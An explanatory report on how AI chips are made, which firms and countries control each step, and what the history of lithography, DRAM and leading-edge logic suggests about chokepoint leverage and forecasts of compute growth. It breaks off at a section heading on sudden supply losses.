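# What semiconductor history suggests about chokepoint leverage and AI compute forecasts

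## How are AI chips made, and who controls each step?

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI systems. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Like other modern chips, an AI chip is a small rectangle of silicon that carries billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches that can be wired together to add and multiply numbers. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors on roughly eight square centimetres.

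Very few companies can make AI chips. The United States limits which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy, and several countries, including China, spend heavily to make more chips at home. People who forecast AI progress often assume that the supply of computing power, or compute, will keep growing at its recent rate. Western governments also restricted the Soviet bloc's access to chip technology during the Cold War, and engineers have published predictions about the industry's progress since the 1960s. This history bears on how much power a government gains from controlling scarce supply, and how far past trends can predict growth in compute.

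Analysts count compute in arithmetic operations. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion, on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Because the world's stock includes many kinds of chip, analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. A thousand chips that each perform 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion usually leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, so two stocks with the same figure may do different amounts of useful work.

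### From design software to data centre

Work on an AI chip starts with design, at companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon that own no chip factories. Their engineers describe a circuit in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires and checks it for errors. American firms sell almost all EDA software, according to *Beyond TSMC and EUV* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, though its figures date from about 2021. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, from firms such as Arm in the United Kingdom.

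Each chip is designed for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. The number no longer measures any physical feature of the chip, but a lower number does mean a denser chip. According to Khan (2021) in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, transistor density roughly doubles from one node to the next. The leading edge is the set of most advanced nodes in volume production, which in 2026 means 3 nm and 2 nm.

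Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon crystal that is 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. The two largest wafer makers are the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. A chip factory, called a fab, then builds dozens of copies of the chip side by side on the wafer, one layer at a time.

Each patterned layer begins with lithography, a kind of printing. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A scanner then projects the layer's pattern onto the coating through a photomask, which works like a stencil, and a chemical bath washes away part of the coating, leaving the pattern. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet light, and the best of them project light of 193 nanometres through a film of water ("immersion"). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres. According to Khan's brief,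 mass production requires at least immersion tools at 28 nm and below, and EUV at 5 nm.

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners (TechInsights, *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*). Each scanner weighs 180 tons and has more than 100,000 components, of which ASML makes only about 15% itself, according to the market researcher TrendForce (2025). The Netherlands also leads the wider lithography market by a large margin, though estimates of its share differ. TrendForce gives ASML about 94% of the market in 2024, while a think-tank report summarised in California Insider's *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* gives the Netherlands 79% and Japan 17%. The two estimates may cover different years or types of machine.

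After printing, etching machines use reactive gases to cut away whatever the resist leaves bare, and deposition machines add new films of metal or insulator, some only a few atoms thick. Other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, and inspection tools check for defects. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes months. Three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and one Japanese company (Tokyo Electron) lead in these tools. These four and ASML were the five largest suppliers in an equipment market that TechInsights puts at $136.2 billion for 2025.

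Most AI chip designers outsource this entire stage to a foundry, a company that runs fabs to make chips for others. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. Its share of foundry revenue rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 73% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. TrendForce's separate count for the latter quarter was 72.5%, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint's next release raised the figure to 75%, according to Lahiri's *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026).

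TSMC's share depends a good deal on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a broader market that includes companies manufacturing their own chips. Intel and Samsung both had devices at the newest node, 2 nm, on sale in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung is still struggling to raise its 2 nm yield, the proportion of chips that work. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm, according to *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

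Processors also need memory to hold the numbers they work on. Specialised manufacturers make DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, on separate chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory could. Three companies, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, took 88% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, going by the shares in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The same three make virtually all HBM, but their shares shift quickly. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 as Samsung gained ground, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's HBM market share jumps to 33%*.

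Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks in one module. In TSMC's version for AI chips, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), both sit on a thin base that carries very fine wiring between them. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has essentially all CoWoS capacity. Ordinary packaging has many more suppliers, and some of them also do advanced work. SemiMedia reported that two Taiwanese firms, ASE and SPIL, took overflow orders for AI chips in the third quarter of 2025.

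The finished modules go onto circuit boards, into servers and finally into data centres, the largest of which belong mostly to American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that the components in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $53 billion in 2025, including processors, memory, packaging and boards. Data centres also need networking, cooling, power supply, buildings and land, which the estimate excludes.

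| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | US firms 96% | about 2021 | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| Core design IP | Arm (UK) and US firms | US 52%, UK 43% | about 2021 | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| Lithography tools | ASML (Netherlands) | about 94%; all of EUV | 2024 | TrendForce |
| Etching, deposition, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | second to fifth among all toolmakers by revenue | 2025 | TechInsights |
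| Foundry manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 75%, 6.4%, 5% | Q3 2026 | Lahiri |
| DRAM | Samsung, SK hynix (South Korea), Micron (US), CXMT (China) | 38%, 29%, 21%, 9% | Q3 2026 | The Korea Times |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | Q2 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | nearly all | to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

National shares in such tables don't always show where chips are made. The Emerging Technology Observatory assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Blackwell chips TSMC makes for Nvidia in Arizona count as Taiwanese.

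### Concentration, chokepoint and leverage

Most rows of the table show concentration, meaning that a few firms or countries supply most of a product. Few firms survive because of cost and accumulated skill, among other things. Concentration alone does not give a seller or its government much power over buyers. That power requires a chokepoint, which is a concentrated step that buyers cannot replace within the time that matters to them. Not every chokepoint gives leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct or capabilities by withholding something it needs.

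Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominate ordinary DRAM, but buyers in China look able to replace them over several years, though they may not be able to within months. If all three refused to sell to Chinese computer makers, those buyers would pay more, wait longer and turn to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer that nearly doubled its share of the world market in a year, to 7% in the second quarter of 2026. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that a second factory in Beijing should take CXMT to about 600,000 wafers a month, not far short of Samsung's present output. It adds that Apple has reportedly lobbied the US government for permission to use CXMT's chips, which suggests that the obstacle there is more legal than technical. However, memory is scarce in 2026, so CXMT could not fill such a gap at once, and Counterpoint expects its revenue share to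 slip as the Korean firms ship more of the newest HBM.

EUV lithography, by contrast, has only one supplier. Its machine depends on thousands of specialised subcontractors, so a rival would have to reproduce much of that network as well as the scanner. In January 2021 Khan reported that China's main scanner maker, SMEE, had purportedly built a tool for 90 nm and was planning an immersion tool for 28 nm, with an expected throughput less than a third of the leading machines'. He estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV scanners and might never succeed, though he did not rule out a surprise.

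A chokepoint gives leverage only to someone who can close it. The United States makes no EUV scanners, so Khan's proposals depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, supplemented by American control over some of the scanners' parts, such as the light source. He also points out that a licensing rule has little effect if officials approve most applications.

How much worse off the buyer would be without the item also matters. Khan compared the effects of different cut-offs when 5 nm was the state of the art. A country without access to anything at 28 nm or below would have had to use chips that cost about thirteen times as much to use as 5 nm ones. With a cut-off at 16 nm, the penalty fell to about five times, and with one at 5 nm, the node where EUV becomes essential, it fell to less than twice. So in 2021, losing EUV, the hardest step to replace, would have hurt least in the short run. The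 penalty should grow if the leading edge keeps advancing and the excluded country does not.

### Moore's law

Forecasts of computing power have relied on Moore's law more than on any other trend, and popular accounts often misstate it. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, described the trend in a 1965 article in the magazine *Electronics*. He looked at the number of components per chip (transistors, resistors and so on) that minimized the cost of each component. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching about 65,000 in 1975.

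In 1975 Moore revised the rate. He expected the number of components per chip to keep doubling every year until about 1980, then to double about every two years. Over a decade, the slower rate multiplies the count by 32 instead of 1,024.

Both rates describe the number of components on a chip, not its speed. The popular version, in which computers become twice as fast every eighteen months, came later, and people usually trace it to the Intel executive David House. More transistors give a designer room for more arithmetic units, but a chip's FLOP/s also depends on how often the transistors switch and on the precision of the numbers. The world's total compute also depends on how many chips people buy. A forecaster extending Moore's law to AI has to make an assumption about each of these, even if the doubling itself kept to schedule.

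### The limits of a few cases

There have been perhaps one or two dozen export-control regimes for chips and national drives to build a chip industry, which is too few to average over. The sample is also skewed, because writers return to dramatic cases like Japan's rise in memory chips in the 1980s and pay far less attention to controls that changed little or forecasts that were about right. Conditions also differ between periods, even ones only a few years apart. Khan's main table of chokepoints from 2021 ranged from photoresists to design software but didn't include high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. Epoch AI now counts those two and leading-edge wafers as the three main bottlenecks in making AI chips.

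## Why does chip supply end up with so few firms?

Around 2000, more than twenty companies made logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at or near the leading edge. In 2026 three do, and TSMC makes most of the output. DRAM is also down to three main makers, and only one company has ever sold EUV scanners commercially. Economists usually attribute this concentration to costs that favour firms that are already large and experienced. But governments also paid for much of the industry's early growth, so state policy is a competing explanation.

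### Fixed costs

A fab costs about the same to build whether it ends up full or half empty. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at more than $20 billion. Part of that goes on EUV scanners, which sell for $250 million to $400 million each, according to American Affairs' *How Intel’s Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) gives only about $2 billion for a fab, but that figure isn't tied to a node and probably describes older plants.

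Suppose a company writes off a $20 billion fab over five years, or $4 billion a year. If the fab processes 50,000 wafers a month, depreciation comes to about $6,700 per wafer. For a competitor with an identical fab and half the orders, it comes to about $13,300. The cost of developing the manufacturing process doesn't shrink with sales either. Each new node needs more equipment at higher prices, so a company needs more orders than before to break even, and those with the fewest orders stop moving to new nodes.

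A chipmaker can stop developing more advanced processes and survive. Cars and appliances use plenty of older chips, and a fab that has paid for itself is cheap to run. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, gave up developing anything beyond 12 nm in 2018, as Khan notes, and it is still in business. But prices for older work tend to fall. Between 2014 and 2019, according to Design & Reuse, revenue per wafer rose by 13% at TSMC but fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at Taiwan's UMC and 19% at China's SMIC. None of those three had gone below 12 or 14 nm. TSMC's newer wafers also cost more to make, so these figures are a poor guide to profit, but the extra revenue helps pay for the next fab.

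High fixed costs may also make the surviving firms slow to expand, because a fab costs so much even when it sits empty. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chipmakers are reluctant to add capacity aggressively even though AI companies want more chips than they can get. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that his company's wafer supply is the bottleneck.

### Yield

A fab sells only the chips that work. A die is a single chip on the wafer, and one defect in the wrong place can spoil it. If defects land at random, the expected number on a die is D × A, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. The share of dies with no defects, the yield, is then

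Y = exp(−D × A)

At a defect density of D = 0.1 per square centimetre, plausible for an experienced fab, a die the size of an H100 (8 square centimetres) has a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%. At D = 0.3 the yield is exp(−2.4), or about 9%, which leaves about a fifth as many good chips.

eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* gives an estimate by two Georgetown researchers that implies a price of roughly $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer. If 60 large dies fit on the wafer, the experienced fab gets 27 good ones, at about $630 each. The newcomer gets five or six, at about $3,100 each. Customers have no reason to pay the newcomer five times the going rate, so it has to sell at around $630 and absorb the difference. If it needs to process 50,000 wafers before its defects come down, it spends $850 million and takes in about $170 million.

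The formula somewhat overstates losses. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. The gap between the two fabs also depends heavily on die size. With a die of 1 square centimetre, they would yield 90% and 74%, a difference a newcomer could tolerate. So a new entrant can survive on small chips, such as those in phones, long before it can make large AI processors at a profit.

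Contracts can make the manufacturer bear the losses from low yields. Goldberg and colleagues describe a contract in which TSMC guaranteed a customer a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. Under contracts of this kind, the foundry replaces wafers that fall short without charging extra. A newcomer with a 9% yield could hardly sign such a contract.

Established firms also have low yields when they start a new node. In a survey of chip buyers from 2005 to 2008, also reported by Goldberg and colleagues, wafers from Taiwan had some of the lowest yields, while Chinese wafers had higher yields, probably because China was making older chips. But TSMC sells several generations of chips at once, so older nodes bring in money while its engineers improve yields on the new one.

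### Learning by doing

Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, partly because yields improve. From 1974 to 1992, the cost of a DRAM chip fell by about 20% each time a maker's total past output doubled, according to a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow that Bown and Wang cite. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar rate, about 22%, in foundry prices from 2004 to 2019.

In the model, a firm's experience is the sum of its own past output at a node, a fraction of its output at other nodes, and a fraction of other firms' output at the same node. If the last fraction were zero, a firm with an eighth of the leader's output would have costs about 2.1 times the leader's, because it is three doublings behind. If that fraction were one half (a figure chosen only for illustration), its costs would be about 1.2 times the leader's.

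The researchers found substantial learning across borders, which works against concentration. They suspect that it travels through shared suppliers, licences, engineers who change jobs and customers who use foundries in several countries. Companies and governments can close most of these routes, and a newcomer would then have to learn almost everything by itself. However, the data show which country a wafer came from but not which company made it, so the estimate of learning "between firms" is an estimate of learning between countries.

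### Customers and know-how

A chip designer can't easily switch foundries. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS, a foundry gives the designer a process design kit, the data needed to design and check a chip for one of its processes. To switch, the designer has to redo much of the layout with a different kit, buy new photomasks, make test chips and check that they're reliable, while its competitors keep selling. Few designers will do that for a foundry with no record at the node.

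TSMC also works with its main customers and toolmakers while it is still developing a process. The customers get a process that suits their chips, and TSMC learns about problems early and has orders waiting when the fab opens. A foundry without large customers gets neither the early feedback nor the orders, and it struggles to attract those customers without a good process.

Even Intel, which has its own fabs, bought about 30% of its wafers from outside suppliers such as TSMC in 2024. American Affairs recounts a Reuters report that TSMC cancelled a 40% discount for Intel after Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, called Taiwan "not a stable place". American Affairs argues that Intel had no alternative to TSMC for its most advanced designs.

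A competitor can't get all of this knowledge from manuals or patents. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that each process in a fab takes substantial expertise to master, and that combining them takes still more. Engineers learn much of it on the production line, by noticing small variations that training doesn't cover. Companies therefore often try to hire the people who have this knowledge or buy the firms that employ them. South Korea's chip firms bought American companies in the 1980s partly to get their engineers, and China runs programmes to recruit engineers from Taiwan and South Korea.

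### From over twenty firms to three

The number of companies at the leading edge fell at almost every step. The table uses the lists in WikiChip's *Technology Node*, a volunteer-run reference page whose text describes the industry as of 2020.

| Node | Approximate year | Firms | Some that went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 27 | Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Sanyo |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 | Infineon, Sharp, Sony |
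| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 | |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 | Fujitsu, Texas Instruments, Toshiba |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | 10 | Panasonic, STMicro |
| 32/28 nm | 2009–2010 | about 7 | IBM |
| 14/12 nm | 2014 | 5 or 6 | GlobalFoundries, UMC |
| Most advanced in 2020 | 2020 | 3 | |

The early counts are a little too high because WikiChip includes companies that reached a node years late. SkyWater and the Chinese foundry HLMC appear at 180 nm, but neither existed in 1999. The count at 14/12 nm depends on whether UMC is included, as it is in Design & Reuse but not in WikiChip. Some of the decline comes from mergers and sales. For example, Hitachi and Mitsubishi combined their logic chip businesses, and AMD and IBM transferred their fabs to GlobalFoundries.

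Intel, Samsung and TSMC were the three leading-edge chipmakers left in 2020, and they still are, but an AI company may not really have three choices. Bown and Wang cite a 2021 industry report that gave TSMC 92% of production below 10 nm and Samsung the other 8%. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* also names TSMC and Samsung as the only manufacturers able to make the leading AI designs. Intel has since nominally caught up, but it has little record of making advanced chips for other companies.

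The number of DRAM makers fell in a similar way. One company's DRAM is largely interchangeable with another's, so a maker with higher costs can't charge more, and a slump in prices can put it out of business. Intel and most other American makers left the market, and by the early 2000s Samsung, Hynix, Micron and Germany's Infineon dominated it. Micron later bought the fabs of failed competitors cheaply, including some from Infineon's former memory business, Qimonda. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were the only large makers left until CXMT and other Chinese firms entered. Having so few sellers can also keep prices up. Samsung, Hynix and Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004 and 2005 to fixing DRAM prices.

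### How ASML came to be the only maker of EUV scanners

*Making EUV*, a company history by ASML's own writer (Hofman, 2022), reports that EUV took more than thirty years to get from the laboratory to the shops. A Japanese researcher, Hiroo Kinoshita, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s and met with disbelief when he presented them in 1986. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

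In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a company called EUV LLC to pay for research at three US national laboratories. The programme was planned for three years but ran for six (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008, *EUV LLC*). ASML had set up a European research group in 1998 with Zeiss, a German optics maker, and in June 1999 it also joined the American effort (Photonics Online, 1999, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*), so it could draw on both. Japan ran its own research programmes, but Nikon and Canon, ASML's competitors in older scanners, eventually gave up on EUV without selling a production machine.

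ASML's head of EUV research, Jos Benschop, had once expected volume production in 2006, but the company shipped only its first prototypes that year. The light source caused much of the delay. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, hitting each one twice, to make a plasma that gives off EUV light. For years the light was too weak for a scanner to process wafers fast enough to be worth buying. Engineers eventually got the source to 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour.

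By 2012 ASML's largest customers had good reason to worry that EUV would never be ready. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research over five years and to buy shares in the company. Samsung committed €276 million for research and €503 million for a 3% stake, according to Evertiq's *Samsung joins ASML’s customer co-investment program*. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV’s Uncertain Future* calls the deal a bailout. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the EUV light source. The first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019, thirteen years after Benschop's date.

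By then, a second supplier would have struggled, because the three companies most likely to buy its machines had already paid for ASML's. The market was also small in units, with ASML planning to raise output from about 40 EUV machines a year to about 60 in 2022. To compete, a new supplier would have had to pay for years of development and its own equivalents of Zeiss's mirrors, the German firm Trumpf's lasers and Cymer's light source. So concentration among chipmakers probably contributed to concentration among toolmakers, because a handful of buyers could support only one EUV programme.

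### Did subsidies cause the concentration?

EUV, like most of the industry, also depended on public money. The US Department of Energy funded the early laboratory work on EUV. The American military bought 72% of all integrated circuits made in 1965, which gave manufacturers a customer while they learned.

Taiwan best supports the view that states, rather than costs, decided who would dominate. In the 1970s the government set up a pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA and bore all the research risk. It then transferred the results to new companies, including UMC and TSMC, and provided $100 million towards TSMC's first foundry. Taiwan's private firms were small, and it's hard to see any of them doing this alone.

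South Korea had large conglomerates, but the state was heavily involved there too. It gave Samsung and Hyundai cheap credit, protected the home market and paid for most semiconductor research through the 1980s. Without state support, both countries' industries would look different.

Many countries subsidised chips, and most of their companies still fell behind. Japan's government organised joint research and its companies led in memory in the 1980s, yet none of today's three leading logic manufacturers is Japanese. The Bush Center opinion piece *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* blames Japanese officials for missing the fastest-growing kinds of chip. China has supported its industry for decades. SMIC received government support worth more than 30% of its revenue over one five-year period, according to an OECD study that Bown and Wang cite, but it remained several years behind TSMC.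 Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's subsidies are not unusually large for the size of its market, so neither too little money nor too much easily explains why China lagged.

The timing of government support doesn't fit well either. Goldberg and colleagues find that governments in Taiwan and South Korea stepped back as their industries matured, and that support worldwide rose sharply only after 2020. The number of leading-edge firms fell from over twenty to three between those two periods. Support never stopped altogether, but to cause that fall it would have had to favour the same few companies consistently, and governments were often trying to keep their own weaker companies going. Fixed costs and learning explain the decline better.

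State policy helps explain where the surviving firms are. In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that running a fab in the United States cost about 30% more than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to foreign subsidies. The association was lobbying for American subsidies at the time, so the estimate may be high. Trade policy also mattered. In 1986 Washington pressed Japan to limit its chip exports, which steadied prices and made it easier for Korean and Taiwanese companies to enter the market.

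Access to foreign technology separates the successes from the failures better than the size of subsidies does. Taiwan had its agreement with RCA, and South Korea's three main chip companies made 22 technology alliances, mostly with American firms, between 1983 and 1985. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China repeatedly sought similar help, but until the 2010s its home market was too small to persuade leading foreign companies to share what they knew. Taiwan and South Korea were also American allies during the Cold War, and with so few cases it's hard to tell how much of their success came from good policy and how much from American willingness to let them have the technology.

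## How long have dominant positions lasted?

A step in chipmaking can stay concentrated for decades while the companies and countries that control it change, as happened in lithography. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995) lists market shares that add up to 62% for the top three suppliers in 1982 and 71% in 1989. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003) puts the top three at 87% in 2000 and 96% in early 2002. The two studies count slightly different sets of machines, but both show the top three's share rising. Over the same twenty years, the leader changed from Perkin-Elmer of the United States to Nikon of Japan and then to ASML of the Netherlands.

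Chipmakers have had steadily fewer lithography suppliers to choose from. But the United States lost control of lithography after about a decade and Japan after less than two decades, which limited how long either government could have used that control as leverage.

### Lithography before EUV

In the early 1970s most fabs printed patterns by holding the photomask against the wafer or just above it. In 1973 Perkin-Elmer introduced a projection aligner, which cast the mask's image onto the wafer from a distance. Cobilt, an early leader in the older machines, tried to build its own version and failed, as a former salesman recalls in SemiWiki.

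Perkin-Elmer then lost its lead to another change of technology. GCA, also American, sold a stepper, a machine that moves across the wafer and prints one small area at a time. Steppers were slower but printed finer detail and aligned layers more accurately. According to Chip History Center's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, the projection aligner's decline probably began in 1978, when Texas Instruments tried to produce the first 64-kilobit DRAM and the lithography wasn't good enough. Perkin-Elmer tried to improve its aligners instead of switching to steppers, and never recovered.

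GCA had about 90% of the stepper market in 1980, according to Chuma and Aoshima. But by Pieczulewski's figures, it had only 10% of all lithography sales in 1982, because most fabs were still buying aligners.

Nikon beat GCA with the same kind of machine. A former GCA executive quoted by Pieczulewski recalled that by 1980 Japanese customers found GCA's stepper unreliable, slow and hard to operate. GCA assumed that a machine good enough for American chipmakers was good enough for Japanese ones. Nikon took a GCA stepper apart to see how it worked, then built a prototype. The prototype was poor, but a Japanese chipmaker installed it next to a GCA machine and helped Nikon improve it over three or four years. By 1984 Nikon had 60% of the Japanese stepper market to GCA's 30%.

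Japanese policy helped Nikon and Canon. From 1976 to 1980 the trade ministry and five electronics companies ran a research programme, the VLSI Project, which spent about $72 million a year, roughly half of it public money. The project ordered prototypes from Nikon and Canon and told them what chipmakers would need. But its payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of what Canon spent developing its machine, and Pieczulewski argues that nobody in the project planned to take over the world market. The growth of Japan's chipmakers probably mattered more, since it gave Nikon and Canon a large home market.

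The American response came too late. Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, gave GCA an estimated $60 million to $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback*. By 1993 many people in the industry considered GCA's newest stepper better than anything from Nikon or Canon, but few chipmakers bought it, and GCA closed that year.

ASML took longer to reach the top. Former employees of the Dutch electronics company Philips set it up in 1984, it lost money for years, and in 1990 its market share was still below 10%. Chuma and Aoshima explain its later rise partly through a formula for the smallest feature a scanner can print:

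R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ covers most other influences on feature size, including the photoresist, the photomask and the angle of the light. At a wavelength of 248 nm and an NA of 0.6, lowering k₁ from 0.6 to 0.4 shrinks the printed features from 248 nm to 165 nm with the same lens.

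A scanner maker can improve the lens largely by itself, but to lower k₁ it has to work with the companies that make resists, masks and chips. In the 1990s, more of the progress came from lowering k₁. ASML placed its machines at IMEC, a research institute in Belgium, where engineers from Intel, Micron and several resist makers worked on them together. Nikon and Canon had nothing similar, and Japanese chipmakers kept their processes secret from them.

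Chuma and Aoshima reject the popular explanation that ASML won because it bought its main parts from suppliers and designed its machines in separate modules. At the time of their interviews, ASML took about as long as its Japanese competitors to assemble and adjust a machine. Buying the successor to Perkin-Elmer's lithography business also helped ASML, and would have raised its share for 2000 from 30% to 37%. By 2011 ASML shipped 57% of all lithography machines by number, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?*. EUV later removed the remaining competition at the newest nodes.

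### DRAM

One way to track leadership in DRAM is by which company first sold chips of each new capacity. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) lists American firms as first with the first three capacities, from Intel in 1971 to Mostek in 1977. Japanese firms were first with the next five, from Hitachi's 64-kilobit chip in 1980 to its 16-megabit chip in 1991. NEC and Samsung both reached 64 megabits in 1994, and Samsung was first with the four capacities after that.

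American makers lost mainly to Japanese firms' lower prices and better manufacturing. In 1985 they filed a series of cases accusing Japanese firms of dumping, or selling below a fair price (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan). Japanese firms held more than 70% of the DRAM market until around 1990, according to Chuma and Hashimoto. The museum's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* gives a peak share of 90%, but this may refer only to the 256-kilobit chip.

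Japan's share then fell to about 10%. Japanese companies lost ground because their chips cost too much to make, not because they lacked technology. Their researchers were still presenting some of the most advanced DRAM designs at conferences. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its 16-megabit chip to 71% of its original 1991 area, while Micron was selling one at 28% of that area. Micron could therefore fit about two and a half times as many chips on a wafer. DRAM prices collapsed that same year. Fujitsu left the business in 1998, Hitachi and NEC merged their DRAM operations into a joint venture in 1999, Toshiba left in 2001, and Mitsubishi left in 2002.

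Samsung stayed ahead afterwards by investing heavily. In one quarter of 2011, average DRAM prices fell 26% across the industry but only 17% at Samsung. An analyst in Design & Reuse's *Samsung Takes Record Share of Global DRAM in Q3* attributed the smaller drop to Samsung's equipment budget, the largest in the industry, which let it offer newer products sooner. The 1986 limits on Japanese exports had also helped the Korean firms early on.

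### Leading-edge logic

Intel was usually the first company to reach each new logic node from the 1990s until the mid-2010s. It began selling 14 nm chips in 2014 and planned to follow with 10 nm about two years later. Its engineers had aimed for an unusually large increase in density at 10 nm, and too few of the chips worked for volume production until 2019. TSMC started volume production in 2018 at 7 nm, which was roughly as dense as Intel's 10 nm.

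Neither capital nor policy explains very well why TSMC overtook Intel, since Intel could buy the same scanners and was spending more than $10 billion a year on research. Intel missed a technical step, while TSMC had growing orders for phone processors, which gave it more wafers to learn from. Intel made almost everything for itself and had largely missed the phone market.

| Step | Leader | Approximate years at the top | Peak share | Main cause of loss |
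|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all machines | Perkin-Elmer (US) | 1973 to early 1980s | 33% (1982) | Technology: steppers replaced aligners |
| Steppers | GCA (US) | 1978 to 1985 | 90% (1980) | Quality and service; policy helped Nikon |
| Lithography | Nikon, with Canon second (Japan) | 1985 to 2001 | 74% together (1995) | Technology: progress needed more partners |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | since 2002 | about 94% (2024) | |
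| DRAM | US firms | 1971 to about 1980 | nearly all (early 1970s) | Price competition |
| DRAM | Japanese firms | early 1980s to late 1990s | 70% to 90% (1980s) | Price competition and capital; some policy |
| DRAM | South Korean firms | since late 1990s | at least 67% (Q3 2026) | |
| Logic | Intel (US) | 1990s to 2018 | no comparable figure | Technology: delays at 10 nm |
| Logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | since 2018 | 92% below 10 nm (2021 report) | |

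The leads that have ended lasted roughly seven to 25 years. The current ones have lasted eight years for TSMC, 24 for ASML and more than 25 for the South Korean memory makers, so averaging only the completed leads would understate how long leads last. The Japanese rows for lithography and DRAM also partly describe the same event, because Nikon grew by selling to Japanese DRAM makers and lost ground when their business declined.

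Policy wasn't the main cause in any row. All the winners could buy foreign equipment, and several learned directly from the leader they replaced, as Nikon did with GCA's stepper. A challenger that can't buy the leader's product would presumably need longer.

### Four sudden losses of supply

Dominant suppliers lose their lead while they are still selling. Accidents and wars show how buyers respond when a large supplier suddenly stops supplying them.

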